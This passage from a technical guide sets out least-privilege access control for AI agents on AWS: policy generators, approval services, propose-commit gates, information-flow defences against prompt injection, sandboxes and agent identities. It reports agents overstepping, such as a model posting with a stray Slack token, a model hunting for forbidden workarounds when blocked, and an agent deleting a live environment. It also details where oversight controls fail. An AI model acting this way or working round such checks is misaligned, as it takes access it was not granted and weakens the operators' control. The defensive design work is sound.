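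PrivLess needs an existing policy for comparison, which new software doesn't have. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot* introduces a free tool that writes a first policy from code in Python, Go or TypeScript. Developers can run it themselves or let a coding assistant call it through MCP. AWS's example is a Lambda function that uploads files to storage and encrypts them with the customer's own key:

1. The developer describes the function, and the assistant writes the code.
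2. The assistant calls Autopilot and supplies the source file, the account number and the region.
3. Autopilot finds the upload call in the code and looks up the permission to write a file. It follows fixed rules, so the same code always produces the same result.
4. It adds permissions to use encryption keys and write logs, which the function may also need.
5. It returns a policy that allows writing to any bucket and using any key in the account and region, because the code gets the names of its bucket and key from settings when it runs.
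6. The assistant copies the policy into a deployment template and narrows it to the function's own bucket and key.
7. The developer reviews the template before deploying it.

The language model, not Autopilot, narrows the policy in step 6. AWS warns that an assistant may change the generated policy and advises developers to review the result. If the assistant copied the policy unchanged, the function would work just as well but could write to every bucket its role can reach.

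If AWS refuses a request during testing, the assistant can ask Autopilot to analyse the error. Autopilot proposes adding the missing permission and updates the policy once the developer approves. This addition grants much less access than the wildcard an assistant might otherwise add after a refusal. Autopilot still treats the refusal as an error to fix, so the developer has to recognise when an administrator meant to block the request. A company that doesn't let its assistants edit IAM can have them draft the change and a person apply it.

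#### Permissions that might be needed

AWS deliberately designed step 4 to include more permissions than the code needs, and says that Autopilot's policies "prioritize functionality over minimal permissions". Whenever code writes a file to storage, Autopilot adds permission to use encryption keys, even if the files aren't encrypted with a key that requires it. The first deployment then works whether or not the bucket uses such a key, and the developer doesn't fix one permission error only to run into another.

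The drawback is that a function may keep permission to use all of the customer's keys even if it never needs one. The harm is limited because these permissions let it encrypt new data but not read old files. Still, unneeded permissions accumulate across many functions. PrivLess instead includes key permissions only when the call itself specifies a key. Its policy is tighter but could fail if encryption is set on the bucket rather than in the call.

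Autopilot misses some of the same things as PrivLess, including libraries that wrap AWS's own. More importantly, both tools work out which permissions a finished program needs. They suit the execution roles of software that an assistant writes, and agents limited to a few fixed tools whose code someone can analyse. An assistant with a shell can run any command, so the permissions for its own role must be worked out another way.

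### Trimming a role after use

AWS suggests refining Autopilot's policies later with IAM Access Analyzer, a service that can identify permissions a role hasn't used. This method relies on past use, so it works even for an assistant with no fixed code. Roles usually have many unused permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions.

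An administrator who trims a role by watching which permissions it uses has to leave the excess permissions in place during the observation period. The administrator also can't tell a permission that the assistant never needs from one that it hasn't needed yet. Suppose an assistant restores a database from a backup once a year, on an unpredictable day, and an administrator trims its role after watching it for 90 days. The chance that the restore falls outside those days is 1 − 90/365, or about 75%. If it does, the administrator will probably remove the permission, and AWS will refuse the next restore when the company urgently needs it.

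Past use doesn't prove need, either. If an assistant once read payroll files by mistake, or because of an injected instruction, the tool counts that permission as used and keeps it. Someone who knows the assistant's job has to review the permissions the tool keeps as well as those it proposes to remove.

Testing can find some unneeded permissions without waiting for real use. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks the permissions requested by a repository's instructions for coding agents. It removes one permission at a time and runs the task in a sandbox. If the results pass the same tests with and without the permission, the task didn't need it. A company could apply this to the yearly restore in a development account, provided someone remembers the task and writes a test for it.

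### Policies written by language models

A model can draft a policy from a plain description, before any code or usage records exist. The published error rates are too high to justify deploying the policy unchecked.

Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, now an old model, to write 100 AWS policies from lists of requests to allow or deny. All 100 were valid, but on average they gave the wrong result for 16.18% of the requests. Even this may overstate the model's accuracy, because most of the requests should have been allowed. With 90 requests to allow and 12 to deny, a policy that allowed everything would get 88% right.

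The researchers also had GPT-4 write new policies from loose descriptions of 47 existing ones. In most cases, the new policy allowed some requests that the original denied and denied others that the original allowed. The researchers inspected the new policies by hand and found them too broad. A more structured description, which spelled out each user, action and resource, produced a more precise policy in most cases, but someone has to know what access the task needs to write one.

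Newer models reliably write valid policies, but a valid policy can still allow or deny the wrong requests. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated policies for 228 code repositories, using three policy languages other than AWS IAM's. After automatic repairs, at least 99% of the policies were valid. They then compared each policy's decisions with those a different model predicted from the same code and documentation.

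| Policy language | Decisions that differed from those expected |
|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 0.4% to 1.8% |
| Cedar | 13.5% to 18.0% |
| Rego | 19.8% to 23.7% |

Some of these differences come from errors in the expected decisions, since people who reviewed a sample of 390 decisions judged between 91.5% and 96.9% of them correct. The comparison would also miss any cases where both models made the same mistake.

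In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026), models wrote code to set up AWS resources. Even the best approach passed only 72% of the IAM tasks, the lowest rate for any type of service. The test measured whether the code met its requirements, not how tight the permissions were. *CloudFix* (2025) used small open models to repair faulty AWS policies. In some of the failed repairs, one model dropped a condition that limited access to certain network addresses, and another replaced a specific principal with an entire account. Both mistakes widen access but leave a policy that looks normal.

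Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, report that leading models inferring permissions for agents in a test called AuthBench also withheld access that tasks needed and granted access they did not need.

Letting an assistant write the policy for its own role creates a further danger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker who manipulates the assistant's prompt could then get it to grant itself more authority. A policy drafted by a model is safer if the assistant that will use the role didn't write it, and if a person or a fixed set of rules checks it against a permissions ceiling that the model can't change.

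### A read-only role by default

Each of these methods leaves some uncertainty, so the starting role should be one where a wrong guess does little damage. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that the Kiro team uses to investigate alarms in its own service. The agent reads logs and other evidence and posts a diagnosis for an engineer. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of its tool calls are reads and that it connects to AWS accounts with read-only access.

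That suggests a read-only role is enough for most of an investigation, and that people could handle the few remaining calls separately. But the figure comes from the team that builds Kiro, and no outsider has checked it. It also partly reflects the agent's design, because an agent with read-only access to AWS can't make changes there. It shows that triage can work under such a role, but not that an agent with wider permissions would rarely use them. A coding assistant that deploys software will need to make changes far more often.

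Read-only access can also do harm. AWS sorts actions into five levels: list, read, tagging, write and permissions management. These levels reflect what an action can change. Parkinson and colleagues note that under such classes, reading private data still counts as a read. In the Lambda study, 354 of the 789 applications had permissions that applied to every resource. If a role had permission to read files this broadly, it could read every bucket in its account, including any that hold customer records or passwords.

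As in the earlier support-ticket example, text planted in a log could get such an agent to post what it reads to a ticket, without writing anything to AWS. The default role should therefore list the logs and settings that the task requires and explicitly deny access to stored secrets, since an agent can escalate just by reading a key for an identity with more permissions.

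## Approving stronger access and checking tool calls outside the model

An assistant with a read-only role can find out why a release failed but can't publish a corrected one. To get the corrected release published, the company can lend the assistant a stronger role for that one task or have a separate program make the change. In both cases, a person or program outside the model decides what to allow. If the company instead added the missing permissions to the role permanently, the assistant would have them during every other task as well.

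### Temporary elevation

Temporary elevation gives a principal stronger permissions for one task and withdraws them afterwards. Suppose the coding assistant running under builder-role must publish a new version of a website, but only release-role can update the function that serves the site.

1. The assistant sends a request to an approval service, a small program that it can't change. The request states the task, the permissions it needs, the function it will update and how long the work should take.

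2. The service compares the request with fixed rules. It refuses roles that no assistant may use, grants routine requests and sends the rest to a person.

3. The person approves the request, narrows it or turns it down.

4. The service calls AssumeRole on release-role, with a session policy that allows updates to that one function. Release-role's trust policy lists the service but not builder-role, so the assistant can't make the call itself.

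5. The assistant receives the temporary credentials and publishes the new version. The credentials expire after 15 minutes, and the assistant is left with builder-role.

Expiry doesn't undo anything the assistant did during the session. If release-role could create access keys or edit trust policies, one approved session could leave permanent access behind. A role that assistants can borrow should therefore have no permission to edit IAM.

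The approval also grants broader permissions than the action the assistant described requires. For 15 minutes, the assistant can put any code into the function, any number of times. If it read a hostile support ticket before it asked for the role, that text is still in its context when the stronger session starts. A company can avoid this by starting a fresh copy of the assistant for the release and giving it only the approved task.

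#### What the approver needs to see

An assistant may write "I need deployment access to finish the release" because the task requires it or because of an injected instruction. The approver therefore needs facts that the approval service has taken from the cloud account: the actions and resources, whether the account is for test or production, the expiry time, and any further roles that the requested role can lead to. The approver should also see any change the assistant has already drafted. The model's explanation can help, as long as the approver knows that the model wrote it.

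The approval decision should also take into account what the assistant has been reading. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, a way to communicate with outsiders and exposure to untrusted content. An assistant that reads public support tickets and posts replies already has the last two. Approving a request to read customer files would give it all three, and an approver who saw only the new permission could not know that.

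#### Keeping the approver's identity out of reach

Approval provides no protection if the assistant can approve its own requests. An assistant on a developer's machine may be able to do this with her command-line credentials or a browser where she is signed in. Approval by chat message is also weak, since Claude Opus 4.6 once used a stray Slack token to post from a user's account.

The approver should confirm from a separate device, such as a phone or a hardware key, under a role that no assistant can assume. The assistant must also have no permission to change the approval service's code, rules or list of approvers, because it could use any of these permissions to gain access to release-role.

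This is easier when the assistant doesn't share an identity with a person. According to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, AWS's IAM for Agents gives agents their own identities so they don't have to use an employee's permissions. A company could then deny approval rights to every agent identity.

#### How frequent prompts weaken review

Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that most businesses have a person review an agent's critical decisions, but many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation because the agents are constantly waiting. Some users stop reviewing altogether. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), many agents now run in what AWS calls "YOLO mode", in which every action goes ahead without human review.

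Even if a team keeps its human reviewers, they may stop paying attention. Suppose a team's assistants send an engineer 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, so she sees a harmful request about every five days. Reviewing takes her 100 minutes a day if she spends 30 seconds on each request, but only about 17 minutes if she spends five seconds. The shorter reviews will seem to work just as well, because even approving every request would be the right decision 99.9% of the time.

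For the same reason, a high approval rate is poor evidence of whether reviewers are careful. A company can learn more by occasionally inserting test requests that reviewers should refuse and counting how many they approve.

Sending fewer requests to people also helps. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send high-impact actions to a person however confident the system is, and let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. If this left the engineer with five requests a day, she could spend 20 minutes on each in the time that 200 short reviews took. But the company has to classify actions carefully. Reading a stored password changes nothing in the account but can give the assistant a stronger identity. An assistant can also empty a database through many small deletions that each look harmless.

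### Separating the proposal from the change

Under temporary elevation, the assistant holds the stronger credentials for a limited time. A survey of AI agents in network and IT operations, summarised in Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, recommends that the assistant never hold them. In the survey's "propose-commit split", the model can gather evidence and draft a change but can't write to production. The change is applied only if it passes a gate that the model has no authority over.

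The gate first checks the draft against rules that a program can evaluate. It also checks invariants, which are conditions that must stay true after any change. For example, a public website must always have at least two working servers. Changes that could affect many systems need a person's approval. The gate then deploys the change in stages, so it can restore the earlier version if something goes wrong, and keeps a log that nobody can alter without detection.

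On AWS, the assistant's role would let it read the account and save drafts, and the gate's execution role would let the gate change production. The Financial Times reported that in the Kiro incident, the agent decided to delete and recreate a live environment. Under this design, it could only have proposed the deletion. If someone had written an invariant requiring the service to stay running, that invariant would have blocked the proposal.

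The gate is a program with a strong role that acts on input from a less trusted source, so it could become a confused deputy. Amazon Q Developer's build system failed in a similar way in 2025, when it ran an outsider's proposed change. So a gate should not run any part of a draft with its own credentials before approval. It should apply exactly the version the approver saw, and the assistant should not have permission to edit the checks.

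The split protects less well against false evidence. The survey describes attackers who plant false information in the runbooks an agent consults, or influence the metrics and logs it reads. If false metrics show an overloaded server, the model may propose moving traffic away from it, and a reviewer who looks at the same metrics will probably agree. The change can cause an outage without breaking any rule. The split also does not stop an assistant from leaking data it has permission to read.

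The case for the split rests more on design reasoning than on experiments. According to the survey, many claims about safe autonomous operations can't be tested because most benchmarks don't measure how often agents violate the gate, how they behave under hostile input or how completely a rollback restores the system. Help Net Security describes read-only help as low-risk and limited execution behind strong gates as defensible, but says that claims about agents that repair large production systems on their own deserve scepticism.

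### Following untrusted data between tools

A gate checks an action after the agent has proposed it. Some research systems intervene earlier by tracking where the agent's information came from and restricting what that information can influence.

#### Prompt Flow Integrity

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an early design of this kind. Besides prompt injection, it covers data injection, in which the attacker's text gives the agent no instructions but the user's own request makes the text dangerous. For example, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds one that an attacker wrote. The agent follows it, as the user asked, and installs the attacker's software.

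Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) has three parts:

- It splits the agent in two. A trusted agent handles trusted data and can use privileged tools, while an untrusted agent with restricted privileges handles everything else.
- It replaces untrusted data with an identifier. The trusted agent can refer to the installation guide and have it processed without reading its text.
- It checks for untrusted data that is about to affect a privileged operation, such as a command in the user's shell.

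In the earlier support-ticket example, the trusted agent would receive notice of the ticket but never the outsider's request for another customer's file. The untrusted agent would read the request but lack permission to fetch the file.

#### The SEAgent framework

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, meaning rules that apply to every program and that no program can change. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes. SEAgent then builds a graph of how information flows between them, and its rules determine which paths to allow, block or refer to the user.

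SEAgent also tracks flows across several rounds of conversation and between agents. This matters because an agent with few tools can message one with stronger tools and get it to act, which is the confused deputy problem again. A rule applied to each tool call separately would allow this, because the call comes from a permitted agent using a permitted tool.

Both systems reduced successful attacks to zero in their tests. The table uses the results that the two papers give in their introductions.

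| | Prompt Flow Integrity | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tests | AgentDojo and AgentBench OS | InjecAgent and AgentDojo |
| Successful attacks | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison | An ordinary tool-using agent | An unprotected agent |
| Task results | Secure utility reached 55.67% on AgentDojo (ordinary agent: 27.84%) and 67.79% on AgentBench OS (ordinary agent: 2.63%) | Task success matched the unprotected agent's, and goal success with several agents rose by up to 10.7% |

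Secure utility combines task performance with resistance to attack. No attacks succeeded against PFI, so its shortfall of about 44 percentage points on AgentDojo presumably comes from tasks it did not finish. SEAgent seems to reduce task performance less, but Ji and colleagues measured task success on two other benchmarks, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. They report that SEAgent raised very few false alarms in most scenarios, while IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools, completed up to 34% fewer tasks and wrongly blocked up to 20% of actions when tasks needed several tools.

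A rate of zero is plausible for such systems because a fixed rule blocks a path regardless of the model's output. But that rate covers only the attacks in the benchmarks and the paths the rules describe, and the benchmarks did not test whether an agent could take over a cloud role.

#### The assumption that only attackers cause escalation

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation more broadly than cloud engineers do. For a user's request q, they let T_q be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action τ for which

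τ ∉ T_q.

Under this definition, an assistant that deletes a file unnecessarily has escalated its privileges even if its role allows the deletion. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that T_q is often unknown in advance, and Xu's results suggest that it may not be unique.

To make the problem manageable, the paper assumes that agents "do not escalate privileges unless prompted by external adversarial input". PFI's threat model is similarly narrow, covering attackers who supply data but not a model's own hallucinations. The assumption was convenient for designing a defence against injections, but current assistants sometimes use stray credentials or work around a refusal when nobody has attacked them.

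Despite this assumption, SEAgent can still help against an assistant that oversteps by itself. A rule that blocks every call to a password store works regardless of why the assistant made the call. But a rule that blocks the call only after the assistant has read an untrusted web page would do nothing if the assistant had read only the company's own files. The zero attack rate does not cover overstepping without an attack, because the tests counted only attacks. A company that uses such a framework for cloud work therefore needs some rules that depend only on the action and the resource.

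### Checks on AWS: AgentCore Gateway and Strands Box

AWS now offers several products that check an agent's actions outside the model. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes one released in March. A team writes rules in ordinary language, and the service converts them into Cedar, AWS's policy language. AgentCore Gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools, checks each request against the rules before letting the agent use a tool.

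Gateway can check only the requests that pass through it, and an assistant with a shell can do a great deal without calling any other tool. AWS built Strands Box, a free sandbox in developer preview, for such assistants. The operating system confines the agent, which can get out only through four checkpoints, one each for shell commands, Python code, MCP servers and network traffic. Every action that reaches a checkpoint needs a rule that permits it.

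The checkpoints share a history, so a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a team can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. It can also limit how many times per hour the agent can take an action, which makes it harder to do serious damage in small steps. When the agent exceeds a limit, the refusal names the rule instead of just stating "access denied", so the agent knows to wait.

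Strands Box also keeps some credentials away from the agent. According to Help Net Security, the agent holds placeholders for the keys the team has configured, and the network checkpoint inserts the real values as requests leave. The checkpoint itself signs requests to AWS. An attacker who got the agent to reveal its environment would not get those credentials to use on another computer. However, a hijacked agent could still send any request the rules allowed.

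The sandbox has gaps. If a team gives the agent direct access to a folder, the agent's reads and writes there don't reach the checkpoints or the shared history. Marc Brooker of AWS also warns that the design relies on complex code, in which "bugs could mean bypassed policy". AWS's API MCP Server has already had such a bug, so the assistant's role still needs its IAM limits.

### AWS Greenlight

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that turns a company's written rules into checks that Gateway or Strands Box can enforce. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how a team uses it:

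1. Greenlight denies the agent all tools and network destinations by default, and the team chooses which connections to allow.
2. The team selects source material, such as procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. A language model drafts rules from it.
3. Greenlight looks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and past calls a proposed rule would block, and decides whether to accept it.
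5. Greenlight deploys the approved rules outside the agent, which can't change them. It can later propose updates based on the agent's recent activity, and the team has to approve these as well.

Step 3 uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to a model of the system instead of testing examples. AWS already uses it in IAM Access Analyzer to work out who can reach a resource. One rule might let an assistant read test passwords, and another might let it upload files to a public package site. Each may be reasonable alone, but together they let the assistant publish the passwords. In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, Millward (2026) reports that Greenlight identifies such combinations of permissions.

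#### What a proof covers

AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the method's logic leaves no way for an agent to break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. He argued that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

Greenlight would not raise that figure to 100%, because after it blocks a step that breaks a rule, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task. It also can't catch mistakes that break no rule, such as booking a customer on the wrong flight when the rules allow both.

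Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* explains that AWS Greenlight searches all the possibilities in its model for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns that case as a counterexample. If there is none, it has proved the rule, but only for that model. Shawn Bice of AWS told Computertrends that the proof applies only to the policies and the system that the customer has specified. Wheatley describes the method less accurately, writing that, according to AWS, a policy that holds in one scenario can be trusted in any situation.

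In the earlier worked example, the assistant could update a function that ran under deploy-role, and deploy-role could assume admin-role. Suppose the company adds a rule that the assistant may update the function only after its tests pass. Greenlight could prove that the assistant always obeys this rule, and Strands Box could enforce it perfectly, but the assistant would still be two steps from administrator access if nobody had included deploy-role's permissions in the model.

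A proof also can't show that a rule is the right one. Greenlight can infer rules from an agent's past behaviour, and if the agent has been reading payroll files by mistake for months, a rule inferred from that behaviour may allow it to continue. Rules that a language model drafts from documents can also be wrong, as Mostofa and colleagues' tests of model-written policies suggest. Greenlight can detect when the legal and finance departments want incompatible rules, but people have to decide which applies.

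The press reports on the launch give no attack or task success rates like those for PFI and SEAgent, and the companies they name mostly describe plans. AWS has yet to add support for multi-agent systems, where one agent can misuse another's tools.

Bice says the aim is to move people from "in the loop", where they approve each action, to "on the loop", where they supervise an agent whose main limits someone has already checked. That would relieve the engineer with 200 requests a day and leave time to study each rule properly before approving it. But each approval would matter much more, because every later call would rely on it. In Bice's example, an airline's agents make 100,000 booking changes a day. If a faulty rule affected 1% of them, 1,000 changes would go wrong each day until someone noticed.

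## Separate identities for agents and records of what they did

A company can apply stricter rules to an assistant than to a person only if AWS can tell which of them sent a request. AWS can't tell them apart when the assistant uses a developer's own credentials. To stop the assistant from deleting databases, an administrator would also have to take that permission away from the developer, who may need it during an outage. If a database is deleted, the log shows the developer's name whether the developer or the assistant deleted it. According to Head Topics' *AWS, AI 에이전트 통제 기술 '트러스트 인 디스' 공개*, a summary of a report by the Yonhap news agency, AWS wants IAM for Agents to solve two problems, excess access and unclear responsibility.

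The alternative is an agent that has its own identity and acts for a named user. If A is the set of actions the agent may take and U is the set the user may take, the agent should be able to take only those in both sets:

permitted actions = A ∩ U.

When an agent can use only the permissions that both it and its user hold, a payroll agent can't show salaries to an intern, because the intern isn't allowed to see them. An AI travel agent can't read salaries even for the finance director, because the agent itself lacks permission. An agent that borrows its user's credentials is limited only by the user's permissions, and one with an ordinary execution role is limited only by that role's permissions, whoever is asking. Matt Garman's standard is that an agent should have at most its user's permissions, but someone still has to decide which permissions the agent itself should have.

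### Marking requests that come from an agent

A condition key is an attribute of a request that a policy can test, such as the network it came from. AWS sets condition keys on requests that pass through the MCP servers it hosts. An administrator can use them to let a developer delete a storage bucket from the command line but deny the same deletion to an assistant working through one of those servers. RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), an AWS-sponsored interview, describes these keys as a way to separate human actions from agent actions.

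Like the server's marker in the log, the keys are missing from requests that bypass the server. An assistant with a shell can send the deletion directly, and a denial that depends on the key won't apply. It is safer to give the assistant its own role and allow that role's requests only when the key is present, so that requests from the shell fail. The assistant must also have no access to the developer's credentials.

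Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, demonstrates a way to identify agents on a developer's laptop that also covers the shell:

1. When the coding assistants Amp, Claude Code and Codex start a tool, each sets an environment variable containing the identifier of its current session. A program that supplies AWS credentials on the laptop looks for these variables.

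2. The program reports the result to a sign-in server that the company runs. App Attest, a feature new to macOS 27, lets the server verify that the report came from an unaltered copy of the program, so an assistant can't send a false report itself.

3. The server issues a signed token that identifies the user and, if there is one, the agent and its session.

4. AWS accepts the token in exchange for a role session. A feature called trusted identity propagation copies the details into CloudTrail, and policies can test them too.

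In Steele's sample log record, the session name combines the user and the agent. Separate fields record the user, the agent, the conversation thread and the laptop's serial number. Someone investigating a missing storage bucket could trace the deletion directly to the conversation that led to it.

Steele calls the detection "best-effort" and intends it to improve operations, not to lock down laptops. The demonstration code is AI-generated, and Steele has not reviewed it closely. An agent that hid its environment variables would look like a person and get a person's permissions. Steele thinks agents generally don't hide. That is reasonable for routine work, but less so once AWS has refused a request because an agent sent it. GPT-5.6 Sol often looked for forbidden workarounds when OpenAI's tests blocked it. For sensitive roles, a company could treat every request as an agent's unless a person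 proves they are present, for example with a fingerprint.

### Keeping the user's name through a chain of roles

The simplest label is the session name, which the caller chooses in the AssumeRole call. A trust policy can require this name to follow a particular format. However, the caller chooses a new name at each step of a role chain, so the user's name can be in the first session name but missing from the second.

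A source identity, by contrast, persists through the chain, and no later caller can change it. Each role's trust policy has to permit a source identity, or the call to assume that role fails. A company therefore needs to update every role in the chain before it starts using source identities.

A company can record the user in the source identity field and the agent and conversation number in the session name. But when an agent runs in the cloud, its own code often sets both fields, so an attacker who controls that code could enter another employee's name. A signed token is stronger evidence because a sign-in service outside the agent has confirmed who the user is.

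If an agent forwards a user's original token to every service it calls, any of those services may be able to use it elsewhere. In November 2026, AWS added token exchange to Amazon Cognito, its sign-in service for applications. *Amazon Cognito Adds Token Exchange, So Agents Stop Forwarding User Tokens* (2026) explains that an agent can now exchange the user's token for one that works with a single service.

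### IAM Credential Broker

Agents also need credentials for systems that IAM doesn't control, such as customer records at Salesforce. AWS released a public preview of IAM Credential Broker for this purpose on 29 November 2026. According to ITmedia, it connects to Salesforce, Snowflake, Databricks, Azure and Google Cloud, and works with the sign-in service a company already uses. When an agent acts for a user, the process is as follows:

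1. The user approves the agent's access once.
2. The broker stores the long-lived credential, which the agent never receives.
3. The broker gives the agent a short-lived token that carries only the user's permissions.
4. The outside system applies those permissions and can record the access as the user's.
5. The broker renews the token in the background, without asking the user again.

The last step spares the user repeated prompts, but it lets an approval outlast the task the user had in mind. If an attacker's text reaches the agent weeks later, the agent will still have the access. The broker can also hand out API keys, which usually work until someone revokes them. ITmedia describes short-lived tokens only for systems that use OAuth, the common standard for delegated access, so an agent that receives an API key may hold a lasting credential.

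In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman proposes a broker that divides the work more strictly. One component decides whether to grant each request but never handles credentials. Another issues credentials, but only on a signed decision from the first. An attacker who takes over only one of them therefore can't both approve a request and collect the credential.

In Hartman's example, an agent that reads performance data, queries a database and sends notifications gets a separate credential for each action. The first lasts 60 seconds and only allows the agent to read performance data. Hartman argues that an attacker who hijacks the agent at that point can't reach the database, because the agent has no credential for it yet. But querying the database is part of the agent's job, so the attacker could have the agent request that credential next, and the request might look routine.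 A broker that issues credentials this way protects better against stolen credentials than against a hijacked agent that keeps requesting new ones.

### IAM for Agents and existing roles

AWS announced IAM for Agents on 1 December 2026. News reports from that week describe a preview of verifiable identities for agents and other programs. This appears to be the technical basis for IAM for Agents, though some reports don't name the product. The identities follow SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs.

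林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that AWS compares the environment a program is running in with an identity template, and the Security Token Service issues a credential if they match. A signed token lasts at most an hour. A certificate lasts 12 hours by default, though administrators can reduce that to one hour. The 12-hour default is much longer than AWS recommends for an agent's role session.

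Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that the service running the program supplies the evidence about it. This should make the identity harder to fake than a source identity, which the agent's own code may set. The article also reports that companies can use the identities in access policies and in CloudTrail to tell apart agents that share an IAM role.

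That last detail suggests that an agent identity works alongside a role and doesn't replace it. Two agents that share a role would have the same permissions until someone wrote a policy that treated their identities differently. The published accounts leave other points open:

- They don't explain whether an agent keeps its identity after it assumes another role, as it keeps a source identity.
- 林 lists Amazon's Kubernetes service (EKS) and AgentCore's runtime and gateway as supported, but not code interpreters or custom browsers. Requests from an interpreter may therefore still appear only under the interpreter's role.
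- AWS plans an identity for every sub-agent, but the accounts don't explain whether a sub-agent's permissions must stay within those of the agent that started it.
- AgentCore already had workload identities, which AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes as a stable anchor for an agent that uses roles, tokens and API keys. The news reports don't explain how the old and new identities fit together.

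Administrators should check these points in AWS's documentation before they rely on the preview. The preview also doesn't cover agents running on a developer's laptop, so a company that uses Kiro or Claude Code there still needs a separate role or a scheme like Steele's.

Microsoft's counterparts are Entra Agent ID and the on-behalf-of exchange in the Azure MCP Server's new shared mode. On Google Cloud, a company can run each agent under its own service account. When a person or program impersonates a service account, Google's audit logs can also record the original caller.

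None of this helps with unregistered agents. A company can't give an identity to an agent it doesn't know exists, as KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out. According to inside-it.ch, AWS has extended its security service Continuum to look for agents, including those on Azure and Google Cloud.

### Following one action through the logs

In a hypothetical example, a company's reporting agent runs on AgentCore. An employee, Maya, asks it why a sales report is incomplete. The agent runs under agent-role and assumes analysis-role, which is allowed to use a custom code interpreter with its own role, interpreter-role. A few seconds later, someone receives an alert that code in the interpreter has read a stored database password.

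| Time | Event | Principal | Useful details | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Maya sends her question | Maya | Conversation 81 | Only if the agent keeps its own log |
| 10:00:04 | Agent assumes analysis-role | agent-role | Source identity "maya", session name "report-agent-81", ID of the new access key | Yes |
| 10:00:06 | Agent starts an interpreter session | analysis-role | Source identity, access key ID, interpreter | No |
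| 10:00:08 | Agent submits code | analysis-role | Source identity, access key ID, interpreter | No |
| 10:00:09 | Code reads the password | interpreter-role | Name of the stored secret | Yes |

The investigator works backwards from the password. The 10:00:09 record contains interpreter-role but not Maya's name. AgentCore, not the agent, assumed that role, so there was no role chain to carry over the source identity. The account's settings show which interpreter uses the role.

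If the company has turned on data events for AgentCore, the investigator can look up who used that interpreter just before 10:00:09. The record shows a session of analysis-role with the source identity "maya". Its access key ID matches the one AWS issued to agent-role at 10:00:04. The session name leads to conversation 81, where the agent's own log should show what Maya asked and what the agent read. Only that log can show whether the code came from her request, from text an outsider planted or from the agent's own attempt to finish the task.

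Without data events, the two middle records are missing. Maya's session is still in the log, but nothing connects it to the password. A session of analysis-role lasts an hour by default, so any session that began after 9:00 could have sent the code. If 50 employees used the agent in that hour, the investigator must consider all 50, plus anyone else allowed to use the interpreter.

Even if a company records every event, the time and role alone won't distinguish two people who use the same interpreter in the same second. Giving each agent its own interpreter and role reduces this problem. AWS charges extra for logging data events, but a company can start with the interpreters that have an execution role. It should also deny agents permission to turn off logging or delete the records.

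### Elastic's rule for new AgentCore resources

Creating an interpreter is easier to monitor than using one, because CloudTrail records creation by default. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, a ready-made rule for its security monitoring software, uses these records. It raises an alert when someone successfully creates a code interpreter, agent runtime, browser or harness with a role attached. The rule is meant to catch a principal that passes a role stronger than its own to a new resource and then acts through that resource.

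Elastic rates the alert medium severity, with a risk score of 47. Elastic advises investigators to check whether the caller normally creates such resources, whether the attached role has more permissions than the work requires, and whether the caller's iam:PassRole permission is limited to particular services. It also advises them to look for later use of the resource by the same caller, which again requires data events.

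Most alerts will probably be false alarms, because every new runtime or harness must have an execution role and so meets the rule's main condition. Elastic expects false alarms from automated deployment tools and from the teams that run them. The rule excludes resources created by CloudFormation, AWS's deployment service. Terraform, another common deployment tool, calls AWS directly, so it will still trigger the rule. A developer trying out the AgentCore starter toolkit may also trigger it.

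A team that makes 40 legitimate deployments a week would get 2,080 false alarms a year. Elastic suggests filtering on the user agent, the text in which a program identifies itself to AWS. This filter is convenient but weak, because the caller supplies that text. It would be safer to exempt a known deployment principal only when it attaches one of the roles expected for that team. If this left two unusual deployments a week, the team would get 104 alerts a year and could review each one carefully.

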